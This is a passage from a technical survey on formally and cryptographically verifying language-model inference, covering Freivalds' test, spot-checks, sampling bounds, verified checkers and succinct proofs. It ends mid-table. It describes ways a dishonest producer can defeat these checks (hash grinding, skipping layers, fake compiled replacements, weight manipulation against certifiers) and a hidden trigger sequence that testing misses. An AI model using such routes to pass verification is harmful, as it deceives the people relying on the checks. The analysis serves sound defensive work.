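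*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of neural networks, and lists follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Applying them to a large model would require defining the distribution of inputs and the correct answers, and understanding the model well enough to simplify it.

Even a good explanation leaves some of the weights unexplained, and the resulting error bounds can become very loose when combined. The attention table is a product of several matrices, each of which is also close to rank one. When Gross and colleagues simplified the matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the error bound for the table was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting accuracy bound was useless. Without multiplying out the matrices, they could not explain why the errors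 stay small in practice. This problem arose within a single attention head, whereas GPT-2 small has 144 of them in twelve successive blocks. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors fail to accumulate. They suggest replacing the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, but this would give a heuristic guarantee instead of a proof.

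## Random checks and sampling

A checker that uses random numbers can avoid much of the work in a forward pass. It can apply a randomized test to each matrix product, check a random selection of layers, or run the model on a random selection of inputs. All three methods lead to statements that hold "with high probability", but the risk of error is different for each. The test on matrix products can pass a false product if the random numbers are unlucky, the check on layers can miss an error in a layer it skipped, and the sample of inputs can misrepresent the inputs people send.

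### Freivalds' test

Suppose a producer, meaning whoever supplies the result, claims that Y = WX. W is a weight matrix, and each column of X holds the input for one token. The test that Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in 1977 draws a vector r with one random number for each row of W, and compares (rᵀW)X with rᵀY. Multiplying r by W first gives a single row, so the checker never has to multiply two full matrices. In this example, the last entry of Y should be 2 instead of 3:

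```
W = | 2  3 |     X = | 1  2 |     claimed Y = | 17  4 |
    | 1  4 |         | 5  0 |                 | 21  3 |

r        = (5, 2)
rᵀW      = (12, 23)
(rᵀW)X   = (127, 24)
rᵀY      = (127, 26)     mismatch, so the claim is false
```

A correct Y always passes. To see how often a false one does, let D = WX − Y and suppose that D has a nonzero entry d in row i. The test passes only if the corresponding entry of rᵀD is zero, and that entry is

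rᵢd + (terms that do not contain rᵢ).

Whatever the other random numbers are, at most one value of rᵢ makes this zero. In the example, only r₂ = 0 would have hidden the error. If the checker draws each rᵢ uniformly from the integers modulo a prime p, which form a finite field, a false Y passes with probability at most 1/p. This is the soundness error of the test. With p = 2,013,265,921, the bound is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a second independent vector reduces it to about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses the same argument for vectors of zeros and ones, which gives a weaker bound of 1/2.

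For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 1,024 tokens, the multiply-adds are:

```
recomputing WX    4,096 · 4,096 · 1,024  =  17,179,869,184

rᵀW               4,096 · 4,096          =      16,777,216
(rᵀW)X            4,096 · 1,024          =       4,194,304
rᵀY               4,096 · 1,024          =       4,194,304
whole test                                      25,165,824
```

The test takes about 680 times less work. At the middle speed of 30,000 multiply-adds per second, Lean's official kernel would need 14 minutes instead of 6.6 days.

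A forward pass contains hundreds of matrix products, but the soundness error does not grow with their number if the producer fixes all of them before anyone draws r. The whole check passes only if every product passes, so a false product is no more likely to get through than if it were checked alone.

### One token at a time

With a single token, X has only one column, x. Computing rᵀW then takes 16.8 million multiply-adds, as many as computing Wx, so the test saves nothing. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes how to avoid this by computing rᵀW beforehand. Comparing (rᵀW)x with rᵀy then takes only 8,192 multiply-adds, 2,048 times fewer than computing Wx.

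A precomputed r has to stay secret, because a producer who knows r before choosing y can construct a false y that passes the check. For example, if r is (5, 2), adding 2 to the first output and subtracting 5 from the second leaves rᵀy unchanged, since 5·2 − 2·5 = 0.

Merbaum and colleagues also found a way to use fresh random numbers for every token. They extend W beforehand to a matrix with eight times as many rows, because testing a few random rows of W itself would nearly always miss a single wrong output. Each row of the extended matrix combines rows of W according to an error-correcting code, so that even a single wrong output affects about half of the extended rows. Checking 31 of these rows at random then misses the error with a probability of about 2⁻³¹. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this check takes 0.91 ms on one processor thread, compared with 8.24 ms for the product itself.

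Proving in a kernel that the extended matrix is correct would take at least eight additions per weight, or about 25 days for the dense 8-billion-parameter model. Most proofs don't need this step. A model generates tokens one at a time, but a proof can check them all together afterwards, with each token of the response as a column of X.

### Why the weights have to be integers

Freivalds' test relies on the exact equation (rᵀW)X = rᵀ(WX). Floating-point rounding breaks this equality, so even an honest producer would fail the test unless the checker accepts small differences. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which is about matrix routines on accelerator chips rather than proof-assistant kernels, measures this tolerant version with 32-bit floats and finds that its relative overhead is inversely proportional to the matrix dimension.

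The tolerance also lets small false results through. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) cites a construction by Or Zamir in which small deviations in each layer steer a network's final result.

Floating-point results can vary between runs, so a checker may not know which result to expect. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which the same software ran the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that a checker can reproduce floating-point results bit for bit on different graphics processors, given enough information about the original run. This helps a checker that recomputes the whole forward pass, but it doesn't make rounded arithmetic satisfy the equation behind Freivalds' test.

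Integers do satisfy it. They only have to stay small enough that two values that agree modulo p are equal. According to *Sable* (2026), a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach 2²⁹, which still fits below a prime of about 2³¹. Merbaum and colleagues choose a limit A for the inputs of each matrix. If L is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, no output can exceed A · L, so they require

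A · L ≤ (p − 1)/2.

In the worst case, a row has 4,096 weights of size 127. L is then 520,192, and the inputs can be any integers from −1,935 to 1,935. Lean's kernel can also use a much larger prime.

The resulting theorem is about the quantised network. Merbaum and colleagues found that quantisation changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2 per cent in three large models. Lim and Yong's integer version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, differed much more from the floating-point version, choosing the same most likely token at only 85 per cent of positions in a test text.

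### What remains after the matrix products

Freivalds' test works for matrix products, including those inside attention, but not for nonlinear operations. The checker has to compute normalisation, softmax and the activation functions in the feed-forward layers itself, applying each to the claimed output of one matrix product and using the result as the input to the next.

The table gives estimated multiply-adds for the dense 8-billion-parameter model with a 1,000-token prompt, assuming each exponential or curved function takes as much work as 20 multiply-adds.

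| Part | Recomputed | With Freivalds' test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and combining the weights | 8 trillion | 8 billion |
| Inputs and outputs of the weight matrices | included above | 2.2 billion |
| Attention products | 0.13 trillion | 2.6 billion |
| Exponentials and curved functions | 19 billion | 19 billion |
| Total | 8.2 trillion | 32 billion |
| Time in Lean's official kernel | 8.6 years | 12 days |
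| Price | $7,500 | $30 |

The non-linear functions' share of the work rises from 0.2 per cent to 60 per cent, so a faster test for matrix products would barely help further.

Mistral Large 4 benefits less because the test needs at least one multiply-add for each of the 1.05 trillion weights that such a prompt uses. That takes 1.1 years and costs about $970, compared with 55 years and $48,000 for recomputing the pass.

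### Systems that use the test

Nobody seems to have run Freivalds' test on a language model inside a proof kernel, but ordinary programs have used it on neural networks for years. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) combined a secure enclave, an isolated part of an Intel processor, with an untrusted graphics processor. The graphics processor computed the matrix products, while the enclave checked them with Freivalds' test and computed the non-linear functions. This gave 6 to 20 times the throughput of running the whole network in the enclave. With two random vectors per layer, the chance of accepting a wrong result from a 50-layer network was less than 1 in 22 billion.

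In 2026, Merbaum and colleagues tested a system in which a server runs a language model and sends the output of every matrix product to the user's computer for verification. For Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, this is about 13.8 MB per token. A laptop without a separate graphics processor verified the products for a token in 8.5 ms, but the network connection limited it to 8 tokens per second. When the same laptop ran the model itself, it took close to an hour for 128 tokens because the weights did not fit in its memory. When the server ran Llama 4, which has 400 billion parameters, the laptop received 7 to 15 tokens per second.

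Both systems rely on a secret r. Tramèr and Boneh show that a checker can reuse it, because n tests with the same secret increase the soundness error by at most a factor of n. The laptop's owner can therefore be confident in the result, but others can't share that confidence because they don't know whether the secret leaked or whether the test was run.

### What a kernel can prove about a random test

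A kernel is deterministic and has no source of random numbers, so r has to be part of the file it checks. It can then establish two facts:

```
theorem few_bad : Y ≠ W * X →
    (number of r for which test r W X Y = true) ≤ p^(m-1)

theorem passed : test r₀ W X Y = true
```

Here, m is the number of rows of W, so there are pᵐ possible vectors r. The first theorem is general and has to be proved only once. The second comes from a calculation with one specific vector, r₀. Together they do not prove that Y = WX, because r₀ could be one of the few bad vectors. To conclude that this is unlikely, one has to know that r₀ was drawn at random and independently of Y. The kernel can't check this, because it depends on how the file was produced.

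It is safer to leave the theorem as it is and state next to it the assumption that r₀ is not a bad vector. If this assumption were added as an axiom and r₀ turned out to be a bad vector, Lean could prove any statement from the false axiom.

### Where the random numbers come from

For others to rely on the test, the producer has to fix every claimed value before anyone draws r. One way is to publish a hash of the values, a short fingerprint that in practice matches no other data, and then wait for a random number from an outside source, such as a public service that publishes a new one every minute.

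The outside source must be unpredictable and beyond the producer's influence. According to Lim and Yong, there must also be a reliable record that the producer registered exactly one set of values before the random number appeared. A producer who can register many versions, choose which past random number to use, or retry under a new session name can pick a combination that passes.

The other option is to compute r from a hash of the claimed values, which cryptographers call the Fiat–Shamir method. It needs no outside service, and anyone can recompute r. But a producer can change a false result slightly, compute the new r and repeat this privately until the test passes. Lim and Yong measured this attack on their own system, which uses a hash to choose which parts of GPT-2 to check. Each attempt took 12.5 ms on a laptop.

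At that speed, a producer would need about 290 days on one laptop, or seven hours on a thousand, to get a false product past a test with a soundness error of 1 in 2 billion. A test that derives its random numbers from a hash therefore needs a much smaller soundness error. With the prime 2¹²⁷ − 1, the probability that any of 10²⁴ attempts would succeed is 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Lean's kernel multiplies numbers of this size in a single built-in step, so the larger prime should add little time.

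| Source of r | Who can rely on the test | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One checker's secret | That checker | The producer never learns r |
| Outside random source | Anyone who trusts the source and the record | Nobody can predict or influence r, and the producer registered only one result |
| Hash of the claimed values | Anyone | The hash behaves like a random function, and the producer can't afford enough attempts |

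Computing the hash inside the kernel could take longer than the test. A standard hash function such as SHA-256 takes roughly 40 elementary operations per byte, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces billions of intermediate values. An ordinary program can compute the hash instead, but then that program also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Spot-checking layers

A checker can also verify a few randomly chosen layers completely and skip the rest. If one of a model's L layers is wrong, checking k of them will catch it with probability k/L. Checking 4 of the 32 layers of the dense 8-billion-parameter model for one token would take the kernel about 9 hours instead of 3.1 days, but would miss a single bad layer seven times out of eight.

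If b layers are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is

C(L − b, k) / C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Lim and Yong used this method with cryptographic proofs on Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, which they divided into 163 parts. Their system always checks the two parts that connect the computation to the prompt and the answer, and selects others at random from the remaining 161:

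| Parts selected | Wrong parts | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.9% |
| 20 | 1 | 12.4% |
| 20 | 8 | 66.3% |

The audit checked three randomly chosen parts of the model. At that rate, detecting a given error with 95 per cent probability would take 160 independent audits. Choosing the parts by hash would not stop a dishonest producer, who would need only 1.02 attempts on average to avoid detection.

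A producer can make the final result false with only one wrong layer, by changing that layer's output and computing all later layers correctly from the changed values. Checking a random sample of layers can therefore miss the error. Freivalds' test does not have this weakness because every output contributes to the sum it compares.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes an even smaller spot-check. The check starts at one output neuron, picks one random neuron in each earlier layer, and recomputes each selected neuron from all its inputs. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, this takes at most a few thousand multiply-adds, but the chance of finding a single wrong neuron is only 1/4,096. The check is better suited to detecting that a provider has substituted a different model, because that would change many activations at once.

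In a kernel, a spot-check proves the full lemma for each selected layer, and these lemmas don't depend on chance. The theorem about the whole model's output must then assume that the unchecked layers are correct. Spot-checks can discourage cheating if a provider faces repeated audits and large penalties, but a single published theorem is backed by only one random selection of layers. With Freivalds' test, checking every layer of a long prompt takes less work than recomputing even one of the 32 blocks, so there is little reason to skip any.

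### Sampling inputs

To check a claim about a model's error rate, a tester can draw n inputs independently from a distribution D and measure how often the model errs. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this observed rate is likely to be from q, the model's true error rate on D.

Its proof takes a few lines. Let Z be 1 if the model errs on an input and 0 otherwise. For any λ > 0, the average value of e^(λ(Z − q)) is at most e^(λ²/8). Multiplying this bound over n independent inputs and applying Markov's inequality shows that the observed rate exceeds q by t or more with probability at most

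e^(−λnt + nλ²/8).

This is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals e^(−2nt²). The same bound holds for an observed rate that is too low, so the total probability of an error of at least t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ gives the sample size:

```
n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

t = 0.01, δ = 0.000001:   n = 14.51 / 0.0002 ≈ 72,500
```

The size of the model and the number of possible inputs don't appear in the formula.

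For very rare errors, a margin of 0.01 is useless, and it is better to ask how many tests without a single failure are enough. If the true error rate is q, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To rule out rates of one in a million or more with 95 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 0.05:

```
n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.000001) ≈ 3.0 million
```

Checking 72,500 single-token predictions of the dense 8-billion-parameter model by recomputing them in Lean's kernel would cost about $540,000, and checking 3 million would cost about $22 million. Because all the predictions use the same weights, Freivalds' test can treat their inputs as columns of one large matrix X. This reduces the costs to about $780 and $32,000, assuming that contexts are short and, as before, that the keys and values of earlier tokens are given.

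The kernel can confirm the number of errors in the sample and check a proof of Hoeffding's inequality. It can't confirm that the inputs are independent draws from D, so the bound on the error rate over D depends on assuming that they are. A producer can also bias the result by training the model on the sample before fixing the weights, or by drawing many samples and publishing only the most favourable one.

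Even if the assumption holds, the result gives little information about rare inputs. A failure that occurs once in 100 million prompts has only a 3 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 3 million, but it would occur about ten times a day in a service that receives a billion prompts daily.

Attackers are a greater problem because they don't draw their prompts from D. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a prompt contains a particular sequence of ten tokens. If ordinary users never type this sequence, random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the error rate on D can be practically zero even though an attacker who uses the sequence succeeds every time. Ruling out this failure requires a region claim that covers every prompt containing the sequence.

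## Verified checkers that run outside the kernel

Lean's kernel performs tens of thousands of multiply-adds per second, while the processor it runs on could perform a billion. A proof can use more of that speed if the kernel checks only once that a checking program is correct, and the program then does the arithmetic for each network as machine code. For a forward pass with weights `w`, input `x` and output `y`, the argument has two steps:

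```
sound:      check w x y = true  →  forward w x = y     the kernel checks this once
accepted:   check w x y = true                         someone runs the program
```

With kernel reduction, the kernel also establishes the second step. If the program runs outside the kernel, its result is only an observation about a physical machine, and using it as a fact in the proof requires justification. Lean's compiler, a proof about machine code, or cryptography can provide that justification.

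### Compiled evaluation in Lean

According to Lean's documentation, when a proof uses `native_decide`, Lean compiles and runs `check` and, if the result is `true`, adds an axiom stating that `check w x y = true`. The kernel accepts axioms without proof, so it will accept a false one if the compiled program returns `true` by mistake.

The command `#print axioms` shows whether a theorem depends on native evaluation. Lean's reference manual describes three standard axioms as harmless and explains that `Lean.trustCompiler` in the output means the proof used compiled code. Since early 2026, Lean can instead list a separate axiom for each native computation, so readers can see which calculations they would have to repeat.

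The name `trustCompiler` understates what the reader has to trust. In an online discussion, *ofReduceBool and all that* (Carneiro and Srinivas, 2025), Mario Carneiro argues that it covers an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler. One of them lets a programmer replace a function in compiled code:

```
def fastDot (w x : List Int) : Int := 0

@[implemented_by fastDot]
def dot (w x : List Int) : Int := ...
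```

Lean can replace a function in compiled code without requiring a proof that the replacement agrees with the original. For example, if the replacement for a dot product returns 0 for (2, 3) and (5, 4), `native_decide` would accept that false result, even though the kernel computes 22. The `@[extern]` attribute similarly substitutes a function written in C. A fast network checker would probably need such replacements, and `@[csimp]` is the safer choice because it requires a proof that the old and new functions are equal.

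LeanCert uses `native_decide` by default, but users can avoid this extra trust by choosing the kernel for a single proof:

```
example : Real.log 2 < 7 / 10 := by
  leancert (trust := kernel)
```

The soundness theorem is the same in both modes, and the choice between rational, dyadic and affine arithmetic doesn't depend on the mode. A team could therefore develop a proof with compiled code and repeat only the final check in the kernel. For one token of the dense 8-billion-parameter model, the middle estimate is 33 minutes with compiled code and 3.1 days in the kernel. A checker that uses machine integers in flat arrays might reduce the 33 minutes to 8 seconds.

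A verified checker can't use Lean's built-in floating-point numbers because Lean's logic doesn't define them. Reservoir's *Conservative interval arithmetic in Lean* describes a library that defines its own, each with a 64-bit mantissa and a 64-bit exponent, and always rounds bounds outwards. Each operation takes many machine instructions, so a network using this library would run at well under a billion multiply-adds per second.

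An experimental tool translates Lean programs into the intermediate language of Rocq's verified extraction, which could replace part of Lean's compiler in the trusted computing base. But the tool relies on unverified OCaml code for arrays and large integers, and a network checker would spend most of its time running that code.

### Code verified down to the processor

CakeML is a functional programming language whose compiler comes with a machine-checked proof of correctness. If a programmer proves that a CakeML program meets its specification, the compiler's theorem implies that the compiled machine code meets it too.

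The best-known checker built this way is cake_lpr. It checks certificates from SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. Suppose a formula requires all four of these conditions:

```
1:  a or b
2:  a or not b
3:  not a or c
4:  not a or not c
```

The certificate first lists `a` as true, with conditions 1 and 2 as the justification. To check this, the checker assumes that `a` is false. Condition 1 then forces `b` to be true, which violates condition 2, so `a` must be true. The certificate next lists conditions 3 and 4, which now require `c` to be both true and false, so the formula has no solution. The checker only follows the listed conditions, so it doesn't repeat the solver's search, which may have taken days.

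In *cake_lpr*'s certificate format, a step may also rule out some solutions as long as at least one would remain, which can make certificates much shorter. Earlier verified checkers could handle such steps only after translation into a weaker format. Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023) note that this translation could greatly increase certificate size and checking time. They designed cake_lpr to check the compact format directly. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, the annual SAT competitions use cake_lpr to audit the solvers' results.

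The final theorem about cake_lpr covers the machine code, including the part that reads the input file. The program may run out of memory and stop early, but if it prints `s VERIFIED UNSAT`, the formula in the file has no solution. This guarantee depends on the correctness of the kernel of HOL4, the proof assistant the CakeML team uses, and of the formal models of the processor and the operating system.

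An equivalent checker for a network would need a theorem of the form

```
if the program prints VERIFIED for the files net, input and output,
then forward (parse net) (parse input) = parse output
```

The arithmetic is easier to specify than SAT certificates. The longest dot product in the dense 8-billion-parameter model has 14,336 pairs of 8-bit numbers. Its magnitude is at most 14,336 · 128 · 128 ≈ 235 million, so it can't overflow a 64-bit word. The proof would also have to cover the rounding rules, the lookup tables for nonlinear functions, and a way to read weights that don't fit in memory.

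Speed is the harder part. Modern processors have vector instructions that multiply dozens of 8-bit numbers at once, but a verified compiler would need a formal model of these instructions to use them. With ordinary instructions, 30 to 300 million multiply-adds per second seems plausible, a few times slower than a conventional compiled loop. That range is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published CakeML benchmarks for matrix products. At 100 million per second, one token would take 80 seconds for the dense 8-billion-parameter model and 8.7 minutes for Mistral Large 4.

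To get a theorem about the network from the theorem about the checker, someone has to add the assumption that the program printed `VERIFIED` for these files. Using the result in Lean would also require transferring the correctness theorem from HOL4. Candle doesn't need the assumption about the program's output because its verified evaluator runs inside the kernel.

### Verified certifiers and floating-point networks

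Robustness certifiers are much closer to neural networks than SAT checkers are. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, verified one in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. The certifier relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a value can change with the input. If the top class leads another by 1.5, and the Lipschitz constant for that lead is 4, the lead can't disappear within a distance of 1.5/4 = 0.375 from the input.

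The certifier calculates the constants once per network. After that, each input needs only one comparison per competing class, which is far less work than propagating bounds through every layer. But a general bound for a deep network multiplies the constants of its layers, so 32 layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of about 4.3 billion. Attention increases the bound further because it multiplies activations together, so its sensitivity grows with their size. This kind of certificate is therefore unlikely to prove anything useful about a large language model.

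Tobler and colleagues also found a flaw in an earlier, unverified certifier. Their example has one input x and two very small weights of opposite sign, so the class changes when x passes zero. Because of floating-point errors, the earlier certifier calculates a Lipschitz constant of 0, so any input where one class scores higher than the other seems safe against changes of any size. The verified certifier uses exact fractions and gets a constant of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

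Even when the certifier uses exact arithmetic, the network it certifies still rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) presents pairs of nearby inputs that a network running in 32-bit arithmetic classifies differently, although the verified certifier had certified one of them as robust. In one experiment, the attacker also controls the weights. The manipulated network still classifies 98.33 per cent of its test images of handwritten digits correctly, but images certified as robust at a distance of 0.3 have misclassified neighbours within that distance. An attacker could, for example, build such a network by adding a huge bias in one layer and subtracting it in the next, which changes nothing in exact arithmetic but erases small differences in 32-bit arithmetic.

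The certifier's proof is still correct, but it is about a network over the real numbers, not the program that people run.

### Graphics processors

Verified checkers like these run on ordinary processors, while deployed language models run on graphics processors. A modern graphics processor reads about 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so it can read the dense 8-billion-parameter model's 8 GB of weights in about 3 ms. The assumed CakeML program would take nearly 30,000 times as long.

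Verifying the graphics processor's program instead would require a formal model of thousands of threads that share memory, and of matrix instructions whose exact rounding the manufacturer may not document. An integer network would simplify this, because integer sums are the same in any order if nothing overflows. The driver and the manufacturer's compiler would remain in the trusted computing base.

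Nobody has to trust the graphics processor if another program can check its results. Freivalds' test can check matrix products, but the checker still has to read every weight.

### Succinct proofs

Succinct cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a model's output without having the weights. The prover first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes all the weights. It then runs the model and produces a proof that the output is correct.

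Someone first has to express the whole forward pass as an arithmetic circuit, a system of additions and multiplications modulo a prime p. The modulus can hide errors. Modulo 7, for example, 15 equals 1, so a prover could give 1 as the result of 3 · 5. *Sable*, a proof system for quantised language models, therefore comes with a proof that no value in its circuit is large enough to wrap around.

The main technique for matrix products is the sumcheck protocol. Take again the dot product of the weights (2, 3) and the inputs (5, 4), which is 22. The functions w(t) = 2 + t and x(t) = 5 − t give these numbers at t = 0 and t = 1. The prover sends the polynomial that should equal their product:

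```
prover sends      s(t) = 10 + 3t − t²
sum               s(0) + s(1) = 10 + 12 = 22          matches the claim
random point      t = 7
left side         s(7) = 10 + 21 − 49 = −18
right side        w(7) · x(7) = 9 · (−2) = −18        matches
```

To claim 23, the prover would have to send a different polynomial, such as 10 + 4t − t². At t = 7 this gives −11 and fails the test. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a false claim passes with probability at most 2/p.

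For longer vectors, the verifier repeats this step, and each round halves the number of terms, so a vector of 4,096 entries takes 12 rounds. For a whole matrix product, the verifier first combines the outputs with random factors, as in Freivalds' test. At the end, it needs only one value that combines all the weights and one that combines all the inputs. The value for the inputs becomes a claim about the previous layer, so the proof works backwards from the output to the prompt.

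The prover supplies the combined weight and proves that it fits the commitment. In Sable, the commitment is the root of a hash tree over an encoded version of the weights. The encoding spreads each weight over many positions, so a false value contradicts much of the data, and the verifier needs to open only a limited number of random positions.

Softmax and other nonlinear operations use lookup tables. To show that every input-output pair is in the table, the prover uses a method that counts the uses of each entry modulo a prime p. This creates another way to cheat, because an invalid pair used exactly p times would count as zero. For 16,384 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model, Sable needs about 700 billion lookups, several hundred times its p of about 2³¹, so it splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰ and counts each group separately.

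### Published speeds

zkLLM was the first system to prove models of this size. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that it took 803 seconds for Llama 2 13B on an A100 graphics processor, and *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives the input length as 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that the 7-billion-parameter version took 388 seconds to prove and 2.36 seconds to verify, with a proof of 183 kB.

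Sable and FlashProve, both from 2026, are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve in November and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them active. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second. The last column of the table is tokens multiplied by active parameters, so it leaves out the computation for attention.

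| System | Model | Tokens | Proving time per token | Proof size | Verification | Multiply-adds proved per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B | 2,048 | 392 ms | Not given | Not given | 33 billion |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 23 ms | 135 MiB | 19 s on one core | 1.4 trillion |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 24 ms | 346 MiB | 40 s on one core | 1.3 trillion |
| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 3 billion active | 4,096 | 21 ms | 106 to 477 MiB | 19 to 56 s on one core | 0.15 trillion |
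| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 1,024 | 9 ms | 19 MB | 21 s on one thread | 1.8 trillion |

These are averages over long inputs and batches, so a proof for a single token would take longer than 9 or 23 ms. The systems also ran on different graphics processors. Sparse models are much harder for Sable. In its two rows for 4,096 tokens, it takes nearly as long for 3 billion active parameters as for 32 billion. According to *Sable*, FlashProve handles a mixture-of-experts model 6 to 11 times faster per active parameter, although at shorter contexts.

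Proving is still much slower than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own integer program for the same tokens. FlashProve takes about 72 times as much processor time as a standard inference program on eight H100s, and 94 times at the heaviest load.

Other systems are documented in less detail. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same Llama 4 model, about 5,700 times slower than FlashProve. It also mentions the company Attestable, which claims 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but has not released its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's figures as alpha results. It also cites a preprint that claims 150 seconds per token for Llama 3 8B on one processor core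 but does not describe its experimental setup. DeepProve uses the same combination of sumchecks and lookup tables and covers every token of a response.

*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes of the activations passed between layers, much as a proof assistant would combine lemmas about individual layers. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kB at widths up to 768, so the proofs for twelve blocks at GPT-2 small's width would total about 83 kB. Several machines can produce the proofs in parallel, but the verifier's work grows with the number of layers.

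### What the proofs cover

The systems in the table prove results about integer versions of the models. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a test text, and scores 1.4 percentage points lower on the knowledge test MMLU. For FlashProve, the two versions differ at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts. If these differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match in full only about once in 1,100 cases. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from an ordinary floating-point program matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer model to prove its replies exactly.

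By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the token that follows the given text. An option covers every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely token. Sable covers the whole reply, including random sampling and the rule for when to stop.

FlashProve-Next, an independent researcher's project, leaves the floating-point model unchanged. Its prover commits to the values the model computed and proves that the results of a random sample of operations are within rounding tolerance. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation increases the number of samples from 315 to 2,073. The proof is useful for catching a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, but it is too weak for a theorem about a specific output.

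### Verifiers with formal proofs

FlashProve includes a verifier written in Lean and a Lean proof that this verifier accepts only statements covered by the protocol's soundness theorem. The Lean verifier is slow and serves as a reference, while everyday checks use a C++ program that has no such proof. Help Net Security reports that the two verifiers agreed on every test. Anthropic does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system, so a reader still has to compare them.

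Song also proves parts of FlashProve-Next in Lean, including several verifiers that work on the actual bytes of a proof. The Lean proofs still assume that the commitment scheme is sound. The project's fastest result is checking an 8 MiB proof in 10.1 ms, but the Lean proofs do not yet cover that type of statement. Checking a full reply from a model with 0.6 billion parameters takes 10.8 seconds in Python.

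No one appears to have verified Sable's verifier, but Lean proofs exist for production Rust code that performs some of the same operations, namely arithmetic modulo the same prime and membership checks in hash trees.

### Running the verifier in a kernel

*Sable* counts the verifier's operations, which makes it possible to estimate how long a kernel would take to run it. For 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, the verifier computes 4.22 million steps of the hash function BLAKE3 and about 11 million multiplications in an extension field, where each number consists of four ordinary ones. By a hand count, one hash step takes about 800 additions, exclusive-ors and rotations. If each takes the kernel as long as a multiply-add:

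```
hashing               4.22 million × 800  ≈ 3.4 billion
field arithmetic      11 million × 16     ≈ 0.2 billion
total                                       3.6 billion

at 30,000 per second                      ≈ 33 hours, or $3.30
```

The check would take the official Lean kernel 5.2 days at its low speed and 6.7 hours at its high speed. Recomputing the same forward pass in the kernel would take 138 years and cost about $121,000. The check is easily feasible, though it would have to run in small pieces to limit memory, and `native_decide` could do it in about 15 minutes.

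A small proof can still be slow to check in a kernel. FlashProve's proof is a seventh the size of Sable's, but its verifier takes 21 seconds on one thread. If the verifier performs a billion elementary operations per second, Lean's kernel would need about eight days to do the same work.

The theorem that the kernel obtains is

```
theorem accepted : verify C x y π = true
```

where C is the commitment to the weights, x the prompt, y the response and π the proof. It does not follow that y is correct. A commitment of 32 bytes has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far fewer than there are possible models, so many models share each commitment, and false proofs exist. The security of the system depends on nobody being able to find one. Sable's soundness error is about 2⁻¹⁰³ if the hash behaves like a random function, which no one can prove about BLAKE3. As with Freivalds' test, the assumption that this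 particular proof is not a false one belongs next to the theorem.

The theorem also refers to the commitment C, but the kernel doesn't check which weights C stands for. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute C from them. Hashing the dense 8-billion-parameter model's 8 GB of weights in the kernel would take at least 39 days, and longer in practice because Sable hashes an encoded version. That is more than ten times the estimate for one forward pass, but the hashing is needed only once per model. An ordinary program could do it much faster, but would then be part of the trusted computing base.

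### The designs compared

Where a cell has two times, the first is for one token and the second is for 1,000 tokens. The estimates for succinct proofs use Sable's speed for the dense model. For Mistral Large 4, they use the range between Sable's and FlashProve's speeds on mixture-of-experts models. The last row adds the time to verify the proof in Lean's official kernel. The estimate for Mistral Large 4 allows up to three times as long for this step, because Sable's verification times vary by a factor of three across models.

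| Design | Dense 8-billion model | Mistral Large 4 | Trusted besides the kernel and processor | What the proof assistant gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel reduction | 3.1 days; 8.5 years | 20 days; 55 years | Nothing | A theorem about the output |
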